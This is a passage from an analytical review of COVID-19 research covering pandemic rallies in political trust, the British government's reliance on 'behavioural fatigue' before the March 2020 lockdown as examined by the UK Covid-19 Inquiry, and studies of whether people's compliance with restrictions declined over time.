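Trust rose sharply among people aged 55 and over but not at all among those aged 30 and under, who faced less danger from the virus and lost more of their social lives to the restrictions. It also rose more among people on low incomes, people dissatisfied with the economy, and voters for populist parties. Trust rose by about one point on a scale from 0 to 10 among people with the lowest trust before the pandemic, but did not rise among those who had started above 6.25.

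Part of that last result may be a statistical artefact. Someone who gives an unusually low score in one survey will tend to give a higher one in the next, because answers vary from day to day. This problem is less serious for the results on income and party, because Hegewald and Schraff did not use people's earlier trust scores to form those groups. The result for populist voters narrowly misses statistical significance in one version of the model, but the effect is in the same direction.

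Populist voters' reactions varied by country. In Italy, they largely did not join the rally, according to research cited in *From rally to reality* (Zoch and Wamsler, 2024). Where people who normally distrusted the government did join, they made the rally broader but probably also more fragile. Hegewald and Schraff warn of a backlash among these groups if the pandemic became a partisan issue again.

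### The decline

Most of the early studies ended within a few months, so they could not show how long the rally lasted. Zoch and Wamsler used a German panel that had asked the same people about their trust in institutions since 2017. Their data cover 21,001 interviews with 6,501 people up to early 2022. They measured trust on a scale from 1 to 4, averaged across nine institutions, including the federal government, parliament, the police and the press. They compared each person's answers during the pandemic with that person's earlier answers, so a different mix of respondents cannot explain the changes in trust.

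In the first pandemic winter, the average trust score in Germany was 0.14 higher than before the pandemic, about a third of a standard deviation. It was as high in January 2021 as in September 2020 and slipped slightly from February. The rise in trust therefore lasted much longer in Germany than in Austria. By the second winter, the average score was 0.09 below its pre-pandemic level. Trust in the federal government and parliament was still slightly higher than before the pandemic, but trust in the police and social media was lower.

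Zoch and Wamsler then tried to separate the effects of time, infections and restrictions. They added to their model the infection rate in each person's district and the share of time since the last interview that the district had spent under various restrictions. If infections and restrictions explained a change in trust, the estimated change for each winter should shrink once they were added.

| What the model allows for | Change in trust, winter 2020–21 | Change in trust, winter 2021–22 |
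|---|---|---|
| Age only | +0.14 | −0.09 |
| Also infections and restrictions | +0.17 | −0.05 |
| Also work, income, health and personal hardship | +0.18 | −0.04 |

Adding local infections and restrictions to the model did not shrink the first winter's rise in trust at all, so neither explains it, but it did shrink the second winter's fall by almost half. Zoch and Wamsler conclude that strict measures such as long school closures and curfews lowered trust. Their figures support this only weakly. No single restriction had a statistically significant effect in the second winter, and the uncertainty around the fall grew several times larger once restrictions were added. Many districts had probably spent similar amounts of time under the rules, which would make it hard to separate the effect of the restrictions from that of a second year of pandemic.

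Fear alone also does not easily explain why trust did not recover in the second winter. Early in the pandemic, Germans considered 50 cases per 100,000 people severe, and by the second winter some districts had more than 60 times as many. But people had probably grown used to high numbers, and vaccines had made infection less dangerous.

In England, fear did not restore trust in the government even in the first winter, when few people had been vaccinated. *Public trust in the Government to control the spread of COVID-19* tracked the share of people who had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the government to control the virus. The share was lowest, at 27.7 percent, around New Year 2021, when cases were at their peak, and highest, at 44 percent, in the second half of March, when cases were low and restrictions were starting to ease. Because the question partly measures how people rated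 the government's results, trust was bound to be lower when the virus was out of control. Even so, the pattern suggests that by then people were judging the government on its performance.

The British rally had probably ended months earlier. *Social Cohesion and COVID-19*, a research review, cites a British Academy account in which the early unity was over by September 2020.

In some countries the pandemic may have been damaging trust even sooner. *When Distrust Goes Viral* reports a survey experiment conducted in Europe in June 2020, in which some respondents were randomly chosen to answer questions about COVID-19 before questions about trust. Thinking about the pandemic first made people less trusting of politicians, the media and the European Union. The experiment measured the effect of a reminder three months after the March rally, so it does not contradict the rally, but it shows that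 the crisis did not automatically raise trust in leaders.

The University of Oldenburg's *How the Covid-19 pandemic has affected political trust* (2025) describes a further round of the German panel, which extended the record to 2023. By then, trust in television and social media had recovered, but trust in the police and the printed press was still below its pre-pandemic level. The police may have lost goodwill because they enforced the curfews and contact rules, while the politicians who made those rules kept some of theirs.

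### Did the rally make people comply?

People who trusted their government were more likely to follow its restrictions. *Trust and the Coronavirus Pandemic*, an early review, links trust to higher compliance and lower death rates. *Trust, Governance, and the Covid-19 Pandemic*, a British study, reports that earlier research consistently linked political trust to changes in behaviour. In New Zealand in 2021, 11.6 percent of National voters were unsure or unwilling to follow all the official health guidelines, compared with 2.8 percent of Labour voters.

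These links do not show that the rise in trust in March 2020 made anyone stay at home. Fear might have led a 70-year-old both to trust the government more and to go out less. Someone who had already decided to stay in might have trusted the government more for telling everyone else to do the same. People also differed in their trust long before the pandemic, so a link between trust and compliance is weak evidence of what a temporary increase in trust does.

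The review also describes an exception in American counties where the dominant view was against complying, where trust in other people could be associated with lower compliance. Trust in other people differs from trust in government, but the finding suggests that the effect of trust depends on whom people trust and what those people want.

People also changed their behaviour enormously without much of a rally. Americans stayed away from shops and restaurants in the spring of 2020, even though their president gained little support. Young people's trust did not rise in the Netherlands, and young adults in Britain reduced their contacts as much as the elderly did. These are different countries, but there is no sign in the British figures that the young needed a surge of trust before they would stay at home. People in England still had fewer contacts than usual as the early unity faded, although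 many restrictions were still in force.

A rally may still have helped by winning over people who would otherwise have ignored the government. Hegewald and Schraff cite several American studies in which compliance differed between Republicans and Democrats, and a rally among both groups might have narrowed that gap. To test this, researchers would need to follow the same people's trust, fear and actual movements from before the pandemic, and find something that raised their trust without changing their fear.

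## How did "behavioural fatigue" enter British decisions in March 2020?

The British government ordered its lockdown on 23 March 2020, two weeks after Italy's. It delayed partly because its senior advisers doubted that people would keep to demanding restrictions for long. They feared that if the restrictions began too early, people would give up just as the epidemic peaked. This belief became known as behavioural fatigue, the claim that the passage of time itself reduces compliance, other things being equal.

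Much of the evidence about the episode comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, an independent public inquiry chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett. In 2023 it questioned most of the people involved, and in November 2025 it published its report on political decision-making.

### From the action plan to the lockdown

On 3 March the government published a plan to "contain" the virus through testing and contact tracing and, if that failed, to "delay" its spread with measures such as social distancing. The plan drew on older preparations for pandemic influenza, which assumed that a government could slow a new virus but not stop it. If so, a large wave of infections was inevitable, and the task was to keep it from overwhelming the hospitals.

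The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) was advising ministers to delay restrictions until the epidemic was nearer its peak. Its chairs were Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England. The Inquiry's executive summary, reprinted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), gives two main reasons for the advice. SAGE wanted to keep restrictions short to limit social and economic harm, and Whitty and Vallance worried that the public would not keep complying over a long period.

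Whitty made the argument publicly at a press conference on 12 March, where he used the phrase "behavioural fatigue" and said that what behavioural science showed was "probably common sense to everybody in this audience". David Halpern, who led the Behavioural Insights Team, a company that began as a government unit for applying psychology to policy, later described the press conference in an article for the team.

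The plan to wait collapsed the next day, 13 March, when SAGE concluded that Britain had several times more cases than SAGE had thought, possibly thousands of new ones a day. Modelling indicated that the health service would be overwhelmed even if people with symptoms isolated and everyone else kept their distance. On 16 March the government advised whole households to quarantine if one member fell ill and told everyone to limit social contact.

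In an open letter about the government's reasoning published that same day, 681 British academics wrote that they were "not convinced that enough is known about 'behavioural fatigue'", or about how far it applied to such exceptional circumstances. The letter probably changed little. As an opinion article in The Irish Times points out, the government's advice was already shifting, and a paper from Imperial College London warned on 16 March of a catastrophic death toll without stricter measures.

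Schools, pubs and restaurants closed from 20 March. By 23 March SAGE estimated that cases were doubling every three to four days and that intensive care units in London would be full within ten days. Nobody knew whether the advice was working well enough. BBC News' *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* quotes a warning from 22 March that shopping areas in London were still busy and that Londoners either found the messages unclear or were ignoring them. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, announced the lockdown on the evening of 23 March to a television audience of 27 million.

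### Who believed in it?

Johnson told the Inquiry that he had heard about fatigue "repeatedly, by both CSA and CMO", meaning Vallance and Whitty. He remembered them linking it to "bounceback", a surge in infections after restrictions ended that would force the government to reimpose them on an already tired public. Johnson had an obvious interest in showing that he had followed scientific advice in delaying, but the Inquiry also attributed the worry about long-term compliance to both advisers.

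Whitty described a broader concern in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 21 November 2023* (2023). He said that from very early on he had wanted a set of measures that would bring R, the average number of people each infected person infects, below 1, the level below which an epidemic shrinks. The Chinese government had shown that this was possible, so Whitty's question was whether Britain could do it "in a way that is sustainable". He also saw it as part of his role on SAGE to point out how badly some measures would affect deprived areas. These concerns do not depend on a general rule that people stop complying after a certain number of weeks.

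According to a summary in RNA News' *Chief medical officer for England and chief UK medical adviser*, Vallance said in a witness statement that Whitty came to regret the remark about fatigue.

The government's own behavioural scientists denied that the idea was theirs. In February, SAGE had decided to set up a behavioural science group, SPI-B. James Rubin of King's College London chaired it, and its members included the psychologists Susan Michie, Stephen Reicher and Robert West. West told the BBC that the term "certainly didn't come from SPI-B" and that nobody would find it in the scientific literature, according to The Independent's *Government delayed lockdown over fears of 'behavioural fatigue'*.

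Reicher went further in a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), linking the fear of fatigue to a habit in government of seeing people as poor reasoners who become "part of the problem" in a crisis. Officials who think this way try to steer the public and do not expect to persuade it. Reicher associated the habit with "nudge", the approach Halpern's team was best known for.

Yet Halpern rejects the idea too. He wrote that his team had been fairly confident that most people would comply with tough measures and keep complying, especially if the government justified them clearly. In a text submitted to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), the Behavioural Insights Team said it had studied South Korea and Singapore and then questioned the limited ambition of the "delay" phase. It said its members were "quietly dismissed as not really understanding the science".

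These accounts come from people looking back on an idea that had become embarrassing, so each had a reason to distance themselves from it. Even so, it is striking that no behavioural scientist has claimed it. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, found that several behavioural teams worked in different parts of government, and she cited the advice on fatigue as an example of the resulting lack of accountability. She also quoted Graham Medley, co-chair of SAGE's modelling group, who described its links with SPI-B as "non-existent initially". The people modelling the effect of restrictions on the epidemic therefore had little early contact with the people who studied how the public might respond to them.

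### The argument for waiting

The case for waiting was more coherent than its later reputation suggests. It rested on four premises:

1. The virus would pass through the population in one large wave, which the government could delay and flatten but not prevent.
2. Restrictions would do the most good around the peak of the wave, when hospitals were fullest.
3. People would keep to strict restrictions for only a limited time.
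4. The peak was further away than that.

If all four were true, the government should have saved its strictest measures for later. At a meeting on 18 February, officials expected about three months to pass between sustained transmission and the peak. If people would tolerate strict restrictions for only two months, imposing them at the start would have lost the public's cooperation about a month before the peak, when it was most needed.

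The first assumption to fail was the timing of the peak. To hold restrictions back until the right moment, a government has to know how far the epidemic has progressed, and Britain was testing too few people to know. If there were four times as many cases as SAGE had believed, for example, the epidemic was two doublings further along, or six to eight days at the speed SAGE estimated on 23 March.

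The idea of a single unstoppable wave was also doubtful by then, because Wuhan had brought a large outbreak under control. Vallance told the Inquiry he was not sure what an alternative strategy would have looked like, since Britain lacked the capacity to keep containing the virus. Halpern replies that it would have looked like South Korea's, which used phone data to trace contacts, checked that they isolated and sent them food, or like Germany's, which quickly recruited 20,000 extra contact tracers. Britain could not have copied either country within a week. But Whitty himself said that the measures that delay a wave are, at least initially, the same ones that push R below 1. If they are strong enough to do that, the peak comes soon after they begin, so there is no need to save the public's patience for a later one.

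Even if the public's patience is limited, delaying a lockdown can demand more of it by making the lockdown longer. With infections doubling every three and a half days, a government that waits one more week starts its lockdown with four times as many. If the lockdown then halves infections every two weeks, it takes an extra four weeks to bring them back to the level of a week earlier. On these assumptions, a government worried about fatigue should act sooner.

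The best reply to this is that infections could bounce back after an early lockdown. Almost everyone would still be able to catch the virus, so restrictions might have to continue or return until there was a vaccine, which nobody could promise in March 2020. It was therefore reasonable for Whitty to worry about whether restrictions could be sustained over the following year. That worry was a much weaker reason for delaying in the second week of March, because a later lockdown would have led to the same problem unless the government was prepared to let a large part of the population become infected first.

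### What was known about fatigue at the time?

Halpern, though a critic, does not think the idea of fatigue was crazy. People tend to stop taking medicine once they feel better, and they find it hard to keep refusing desserts. But other efforts, such as cycling to work, get easier as they become habits. He also repeats Reicher's point that being tired of something is different from giving it up, since runners get tired but keep going.

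Two kinds of earlier evidence bore more directly on the question. Halpern cites a review of behaviour in quarantine by Rubin and colleagues, which he says showed that compliance tended to be very high. He also cites records from American cities in the 1918–19 influenza pandemic, where compliance was high at first and began to weaken only in later lockdowns.

This evidence counted against the prediction that people would soon give up, but it did not show how long they would keep complying. Quarantine usually applies to people who may have been exposed to a disease and ends after days or weeks, whereas the government was considering months of restrictions for everyone. The American record suggests that a first lockdown was likely to hold but that repeated ones might not, which is close to what Johnson says his advisers feared.

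The article in The Irish Times defends the British advice as based on theory, modelling, past epidemics and extensive opinion polling, and argues that behavioural science can seldom resolve such disputes. It describes the uncertainty fairly, but that uncertainty was no reason to assume fatigue would happen. The open letter was more careful. Its signatories did not deny that people might tire, but said, correctly in March 2020, that too little was known to justify relying on it.

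### The Inquiry's verdict and the 23,000 deaths

Hallett was harsher, writing in the executive summary that the concept "had no grounding in behavioural science and proved damaging", given the need to act sooner and more decisively. This is hard to dispute as a judgement on the term and on how confidently officials used it. But it goes too far if it means there was no evidence that people ever tire of restrictions, since Halpern's examples include some. Whether compliance fell later in the pandemic is a separate question, which nobody could have answered in March 2020.

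The Inquiry also estimated from modelling that England would have had about 23,000 fewer deaths (48 percent) in the first wave, up to 1 July 2020, if the lockdown had begun on or immediately after 16 March, a week earlier than it did. These figures imply a total of about 48,000 deaths with the lockdown when it actually began. Jonathan Van-Tam, Whitty's deputy, had told the hearings that the lockdown should have come seven to 14 days earlier (BBC News, 2023).

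A week can matter this much because infections were growing so fast. If they had quadrupled during that week, starting a week earlier should have prevented about three-quarters of the deaths. The modelled figure is only half, probably because people were already cutting their contacts after the advice of 16 March.

Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two epidemiologists who have long criticised lockdowns, object that the 23,000 figure comes from a scenario exercise. Such exercises model what would follow from a set of assumptions, and Whitty himself told the Inquiry that scenarios "were not meant to be predictions". GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reports their view that Hallett gave the figure too much weight by presenting it as a historical finding. A critic in UnHerd (2025) complains that the Inquiry would not consider the peer-reviewed research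 on whether lockdowns reduced deaths.

The objection about scenarios is right about the precise number. No one can observe what would have happened if England had locked down on 16 March, and "approximately 23,000" sounds more certain than any such estimate can be. The count also stops in July, so it does not account for any deaths that an earlier lockdown would only have postponed to the autumn. But the direction of the effect is hardly in doubt, because cutting contacts a week sooner prevents many infections when they are doubling twice a week.

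The American border comparisons give some support to the UnHerd complaint, but they measured orders that were mostly added to earlier restrictions. In Britain, a lockdown on 16 March would have closed schools and pubs four days earlier, as well as keeping people at home.

The estimate also holds only if people would have obeyed a lockdown on 16 March about as well as they obeyed the real one a week later, when more people had died and the public had had longer to become frightened. The Danish experience suggests that they would have. Danes cut their spending sharply after a shutdown announced before their country's first death, and Swedes did much the same under milder rules, so alarm was evidently spreading across borders faster than deaths were.

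### How much did the idea matter?

Reicher blames the fear of fatigue directly for the delay, and so for tens of thousands of deaths. Christina Pagel is more cautious in *How the government failed on behavioural science during the pandemic*. She is a mathematician who belonged to Independent SAGE, a group of scientists that often criticised the government, so she had no reason to play down the government's mistakes. She notes that SAGE recommended a lockdown only a few days to a week before 23 March. The idea of fatigue therefore probably did its harm earlier, by delaying serious consideration of a lockdown. She thinks nobody can now know whether a better understanding of behaviour would have changed the date of the lockdown.

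The order of events supports Pagel. SAGE's plan to wait broke down on 13 March because of new case numbers, and the government began to act within three days. Little new evidence about fatigue appeared in that time, apart from a study suggesting the public would tolerate stricter measures. If belief in fatigue had been the main obstacle to acting, new case numbers alone should not have removed it so quickly. Ignorance of how far the virus had spread looks like the bigger cause of the delay.

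Officials also had other reasons for delay. They were working from a plan for influenza. Whitty thought that few ministers fully grasped how quickly exponential growth turns small numbers into large ones. BBC News quotes the Inquiry's finding that he also "did not wish the UK to be the first country to abandon containment". Halpern, who attended the SAGE meeting of 13 March, wrote "WE ARE NOT READY" in his notepad after hearing that the figures on hospital capacity were confused and that testing and tracing were about to stop.

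The estimate of 23,000 deaths concerns the week from 16 to 23 March, when the government had already given up waiting for the peak and was hoping that advice and closures would be enough. The argument about behavioural fatigue had most influence before then, so it would also be a mistake to attribute those deaths to it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* concludes that if the milder restrictions had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary. If the fear of fatigue helped to delay those restrictions, it may have led the government to ask more of the public later.

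Waiting may also have made people less alarmed than they should have been. SAGE had advised that large sporting events carried fairly little risk, partly because fans might otherwise crowd into pubs to watch. Whitty still thinks the analysis was right, but he told the Inquiry that he and his colleagues had overlooked the message that letting the events go ahead would send. People who saw full stadiums concluded that the government couldn't be very worried.

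## Did people tire of complying?

By the end of 2020, researchers had enough data to check the prediction that had worried British officials in March, that people would tire of complying. In many countries people were going out more than they had in the first lockdown. Commentators often attributed this to fatigue, though the restrictions, people's fear of the virus and their finances had also changed since the spring.

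### What would count as fatigue?

Compliance depends on at least four things: how dangerous people think the virus is, what the rules demand, whether people have the means to comply (money, space and information), and how long they have been complying already. In its simplest form,

compliance = a + b × perceived risk + c × rules + d × means + e × months

Behavioural fatigue is the claim that e is negative. Researchers can't observe e directly, so when compliance falls, they have to work out how much of the fall the other terms explain.

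An example with invented numbers shows how easily this can go wrong. Suppose compliance is the percentage of their usual contacts that people avoid, the other quantities run from 0 to 100, and

compliance = 10 + 0.4 × perceived risk + 0.3 × rules + 0.2 × means + 0 × months

| | Perceived risk | Rules | Means | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 80 | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| August | 40 | 60 | 50 | 54 |

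Compliance falls by 26 points even though fatigue is zero. Reduced fear accounts for 16 points of the fall, looser rules for 6, and people's shrinking means for 4. A researcher with data only on the rules could explain just 6 points, and the remaining 20, or 5 points a month, would look like fatigue.

Researchers can also miss fatigue that is real. If people tire of complying while the danger grows, the two effects can cancel out and compliance will look steady. The most informative comparison is therefore between two periods with similar danger, rules and means to comply, such as two lockdowns several months apart.

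*Behavioral Fatigue* (Harvey, 2020) describes 13 surveys carried out in Hong Kong between April and November 2009, during the influenza pandemic. Social distancing declined over those months, but so did people's worry about catching the disease, so the decline is weak evidence of fatigue.

Nigel Harvey, a psychologist at University College London who signed the open letter of March 2020, defines fatigue more narrowly than the equation does. He thinks it should work like muscle fatigue. People should feel exhausted, recover after a rest, and need a longer rest after a longer or harder effort. Someone who breaks the rules because they miss their friends more each month is fatigued according to the equation, because time alone has made compliance harder, but not by Harvey's definition. Part of the scientific dispute is about which definition to use.

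### Distancing fell while mask-wearing rose

A team that included members of the Oxford project behind the Stringency Index ran the largest test. *Flagging vs. rising adherence* (Petherick, 2021) describes plotting phone records against the Oxford data in August 2020. In many countries, movement had gradually risen, often while the rules remained as strict as ever, and had then levelled off well below normal.

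The team then combined 238,797 survey responses from 14 countries between April and November 2020, Google's mobility data for 124 countries up to early December, and the Oxford record of restrictions. They took the first 30 days after each country's first compulsory measure as a baseline and estimated how far behaviour moved from it, after accounting for the strictness of eight kinds of restriction.

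| Measure | Change after 5 to 6 months | Change at the end of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding gatherings (five-point scale) | −0.68 | −0.54 |
| Avoiding going out (five-point scale) | −0.54 | −0.46 |
| Wearing a mask (five-point scale) | +0.73 | +0.99 |
| Time spent at home (percentage points) | −6.8 | −6.0 |
| Visits to shops and leisure venues (percentage points) | +19.3 | +15.6 |

The surveys ended seven to eight months after the first measure, and the phone data ended eight to nine months after it. Distancing fell fastest at first, reached its lowest point after five or six months, and then recovered slightly. Mask-wearing rose throughout, by more than the spread of mask rules would predict.

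The fall in compliance was large. At the low point, average distancing scores in the surveys were 15 percent below the baseline. In the phone data, people had reversed about 45 percent of their initial change in behaviour, beyond what looser rules would explain, but had kept more than half of it.

Time and strictness were hard to separate because many governments relaxed their rules as the months went by. The team therefore gave the restrictions credit for all the variation that either could explain, and found that time still predicted what was left. This makes it unlikely that the fall was only a response to looser rules.

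Perceived risk was harder to account for because the surveys did not repeatedly ask people how afraid they were. The team used substitutes: whether deaths were rising, how often people searched for "COVID" on Google, and the season's usual temperature. Adding these to the model shrank the fall in the phone data from about 45 to about 35 percent of the baseline and made the later recovery even smaller. None of the substitutes captures the shock of March 2020, when the disease was new and the news from Italy was terrible. If people were more frightened that month than the death figures alone would have made them, their later calm would appear in the model as an effect of time passing.

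Petherick argues that the rise in mask-wearing supports the fatigue explanation. If people had mainly been responding to danger, they would have taken more of every precaution when things looked bad and fewer when things improved. Instead, mask-wearing rose while distancing fell. This fits the idea that people get used to an easy precaution, as they do to seat belts, but find a demanding one harder to keep up over time.

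Other possible explanations for the mask figures weaken this argument. Some countries were short of masks in the spring, and official advice on masks became clearer later. People may also have replaced one precaution with another, wearing a mask so that they could go to the shops with less risk. The figures do rule out a general loss of willingness to take any precaution.

### Age, illness and trust

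Distancing declined similarly in nearly every group. People over 60 began 0.33 points above those aged 30 and under on the five-point scale, and women began 0.19 points above men, but neither gap changed much. People with a chronic illness that put them at greater risk were an exception. They began 0.16 points above healthier people, and after six to seven months the gap had grown by another 0.19 points because their distancing declined less, which suggests that perceived risk mattered.

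Lack of money does not seem to explain the differences between countries. Visits to shops and leisure venues rose by 21.5 points from the baseline in high-income countries and by 14.7 in low-income ones, although people in low-income countries had initially cut their visits less.

Trust between people made more difference. The team divided 50 countries by the share of residents who say most people can be trusted. In the less trusting half, visits rose to as much as 24.2 points above the baseline, compared with 15.1 in the more trusting half. Trust in institutions had no clear effect. The researchers' explanation is that staying at home is worth the trouble only if strangers are doing it too. But the more trusting countries had cut their visits by about 14 points less in the first month, and the gap had closed by the end of the period. Their smaller initial cut may partly explain why their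 visits rose less.

### Other evidence from phones

Smyth (2022), in *The fading impact of lockdowns*, reached a similar conclusion from 125 countries between March 2020 and February 2021. He measured how closely movement followed the restrictions and found that the link weakened after June 2020. But a population that stayed at home regardless of the rules would score badly on this measure, because its movements would not follow the restrictions. Fear and restrictions also rose together in March 2020, which would have made the early link look stronger than it was.

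Smyth's simpler averages are easier to interpret. When governments were tightening restrictions, the typical strictness score was just over 70 in the spring and about 65 the following winter. People reduced their movement by 42 percent in the spring but by only 24 percent in the winter. Movement rebounded far more than the rules loosened, but these averages do not show whether the cause was time, reduced fear or better knowledge of which outings were safe.

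Italy came closer to holding the rules constant. From November 2020 each region was in a yellow, orange or red tier, each with fixed restrictions, so researchers could watch behaviour change within a tier. *Impact of tiered restrictions on human activities and the epidemiology* reports that movement dropped sharply when the tiers began and then stayed roughly stable, except for a possible decline in compliance in the red tier. *Evidence of pandemic fatigue associated with stricter tiered COVID-19 restrictions* also links fatigue to the stricter tiers. Fatigue should appear first in those tiers if it depends on how much people are giving up. The test is imperfect because regions moved between tiers according to local infections and hospital capacity, and people in a region that had spent weeks in the red tier might have had good reason to feel safer.

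### How many people declined?

Average compliance can fall because everyone relaxes a little or because a few people stop complying. To tell these apart, *Trajectories of Compliance With COVID-19 Related Guidelines* (Wright, Steptoe and Fancourt, 2022) tracked individual compliance among 50,851 British adults who took part in a University College London study, answering at least three times between April 2020 and February 2021. Each time, they rated how far they were following official recommendations, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much so").

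The researchers used a statistical method that sorts people into groups whose answers follow a similar curve over time. They settled on four groups:

- 32.8 percent reported high compliance throughout.
- 28.7 percent and 24 percent, in two separate groups, started high, slipped over the summer, and returned to roughly their old level in the second wave.
- 14.6 percent declined sharply during the first lockdown and only partly recovered.

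About 85 percent of people said they were complying roughly as well in the second wave as in the first. Even the group that reported declining compliance rated itself at around 5 out of 7 in February 2021.

This is close to the comparison between two lockdowns needed to test for fatigue, and it shows no lasting decline in compliance for most people. But deaths were higher in the second wave, which should have made people more careful and could have hidden some fatigue.

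The true share of people whose compliance declined was probably above 15 percent. Participants had volunteered for a study about COVID-19, three-quarters of them were women, and more than two-thirds had a degree. Weighting the sample can correct for sex and education but not for an unusual interest in the pandemic. Less compliant people were also more likely to drop out of the study.

A Canadian study, *Beyond what meets the eye* (Ramazan Ali, Lacourse and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,984 people six times between April and July 2020 and classed just over half of them as starting with high compliance that then decreased. The apparent contradiction with the British study may come mostly from the dates. The two British groups whose compliance slipped over the summer and then recovered make up 53 percent of the sample, and a study that ended in July would have recorded their decline but not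 their recovery.

*Who develops pandemic fatigue?* (Taylor, Rachor and Asmundson, 2022) gives the lowest estimate. Of the 5,812 American and Canadian adults recruited in the pandemic's second year, 8 percent reported that their distancing had progressively declined over the previous year. This figure depends on people remembering and admitting their own lapses.

In Britain, people whose compliance declined tended to be younger, healthier, more inclined to take risks, and less empathetic and conscientious. Crowding at home or in the neighbourhood made little difference. In the North American study, they were also younger and rated themselves as better off.

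### The Pandemic Fatigue Scale

Most of these studies did not measure how tired people were. Taylor and colleagues asked about burnout from the pandemic, and found more of it among people whose distancing had declined. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* (Lilleholt, Zettler and colleagues, 2023) presents six statements for measuring weariness with the precautions and with COVID-19 news. People rate each statement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). Three are about information: being tired of COVID-19 discussions in the media, being sick of hearing about the disease, and changing the subject when friends bring it up. The other three are about behaviour: feeling strained by the rules, being tired of holding back to protect the most vulnerable, and losing the spirit to fight the virus.

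The researchers tested the scale on 34,582 responses from Denmark and Germany. Answers to the six statements divided into the two expected parts, and the scale worked broadly the same way in both countries. People with higher scores tended to trust institutions less, feel more negative emotions such as boredom and stress, and sense less danger from the virus. They also tended to be younger.

Pandemic fatigue in this sense clearly existed. Scores rose from October 2020 to March 2021 but had fallen by September as the pandemic eased. Measurement began only in the autumn of 2020, so there is no record of fatigue during the first lockdown.

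The link to behaviour was weaker. In both countries, a person whose fatigue score was one standard deviation higher reported about 0.2 standard deviations less distancing. The link with mask-wearing was weaker still. The link with keeping up with the news was much stronger, at about 0.5, but partly because half of the statements used to measure fatigue are about being tired of the news.

More importantly, most of the link between fatigue and compliance came from differences between people: Danes who were generally weary distanced less than other Danes. Behavioural fatigue is the claim that people comply less as they grow more tired. The Danish data included a panel that answered repeatedly, so the researchers could test this by checking whether people complied less at times when they were more tired than usual. They found no clear effect on distancing or mask-wearing, and only slight effects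 on hygiene and following the news.

Lilleholt and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,584 Americans. One group wrote a few sentences about things that had recently demotivated them from taking precautions, a second wrote about things that had motivated them, and a third wrote about ordinary events.

| Group wrote about | Average fatigue | Average intention to comply |
|---|---|---|
| What motivated them | 3.08 | 5.94 |
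| Ordinary events | 3.29 | 5.86 |
| What demotivated them | 3.55 | 5.65 |

Because the researchers assigned the groups at random, the writing task must have caused the difference in intentions, but it is less clear that fatigue was the reason. People who have just listed their reasons for not complying will express less intention to comply, whether or not they feel worn out. The task changed motivation for a few minutes and did not reproduce months of restrictions, and the researchers did not check what participants did afterwards. The study provides the best experimental evidence on the question, but little evidence about the effect of time.

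### Weariness or circumstances?

Susan Michie and Robert West, who both advised the British government, joined Harvey in October 2020 to argue against the idea of fatigue in The BMJ's *The concept of “fatigue” in tackling covid-19*. They distinguish three meanings of the word, none of which has to lead to disobedience: a feeling of tiredness, a reduced ability to perform a task, and distress from a long unpleasant experience.

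An analysis of British surveys found little sign that compliance was wearing out. Most people had reported following most of the rules since March, and intentions to comply had stayed high. The share following all the rules had dropped at first but had hardly changed since July. Where compliance had fallen, the analysis pointed to financial worries, confusing rules and lost trust in the government.

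The British surveys show much the same pattern as Petherick's team found, with compliance falling early and then levelling off. Michie, West and Harvey emphasise the levelling off, because fatigue should have kept reducing compliance. Petherick's team emphasise the fall, though they too had expected a steadier decline than they found. The two groups disagree more about whether "fatigue" is a good name for this pattern than about what happened.

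In *Pandemic fatigue?*, a January 2021 article, Reicher and Drury go further and blame most non-compliance on people's circumstances. They report that compliance with strict rules stayed above 90 percent even though many people were suffering financially and psychologically. The clear exception was self-isolation, which only about 18 percent of infected people and their contacts carried out in full. Self-isolation takes money, space and someone to do the shopping. In the first lockdown, the poorest people were three times less likely than the richest to self-isolate, although they were just as motivated. New York City offered people who were isolating money, hotel rooms, food and even pet care, and Reicher and Drury put compliance there as high as 95 percent, though that figure rests partly on a personal communication from one of the mayor's advisers.

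They also explain why so many people believed in fatigue. The news covers house parties but not quiet evenings at home, so people overestimate how often others break the rules. *Exploring the influence of behavioural, normative and control beliefs*, which interviewed Canadians, fits this explanation. Most participants cited fatigue to explain why others broke the rules, but few mentioned it when discussing their own behaviour. Participants may also have been reluctant to admit their own lapses. The figure of 90 percent has the same weakness, since it comes largely from self-reports.

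Reicher and Drury are convincing about self-isolation. Compliance with it was low from the start, so fatigue cannot be the reason. But a constant obstacle cannot explain why distancing declined. Lack of means could explain the decline only if people's means shrank, for example as their savings ran out, and there is some evidence that they did. *Predictors for adherent behavior in the COVID-19 pandemic* cites a survey of 20,054 people in Spain, where compliance fell between April and September 2020. Psychological strain best predicted compliance at the start, and economic hardship mattered more by the end.

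Wright and colleagues, however, say their results on individuals do not support a mainly material explanation, because personality and attitudes to risk were better predictors of declining compliance than crowded housing was. Each explanation may be right about different behaviour. A delivery driver with a positive test may go to work to avoid losing a week's pay, while a healthy 22-year-old may start seeing friends again because the danger seems remote.

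Compliance declined, but most people were still making large changes to their lives after nine months. Phone data showed the decline in countries of every income level, so it was not just an impression created by news reports of parties. Distancing became harder to sustain than mask-wearing, and anyone planning a long period of demanding restrictions can expect some early loss of compliance. It remains unknown how much of that loss was due to time itself, because no study measured the same people's fear, means and behaviour from the first weeks onwards.

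Harvey's comparison with a muscle predicts that people will recover after a rest. Most people in Britain did return to their earlier level of compliance after a summer of looser rules, but deaths rose again at the same time, so rest, fear or both may explain the return.

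## How did support for restrictions change, during the pandemic and since?

In a University of Göttingen survey taken shortly before the German government announced the first easing of restrictions in spring 2020, 70 percent of respondents thought the measures were appropriate on the whole, 16 percent found them too weak and 15 percent found them excessive. Support was also broad at first in other democracies. It weakened over the following two years, though less than one might assume from the protests, and in the United States it split along party lines.

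### Early support and its decline

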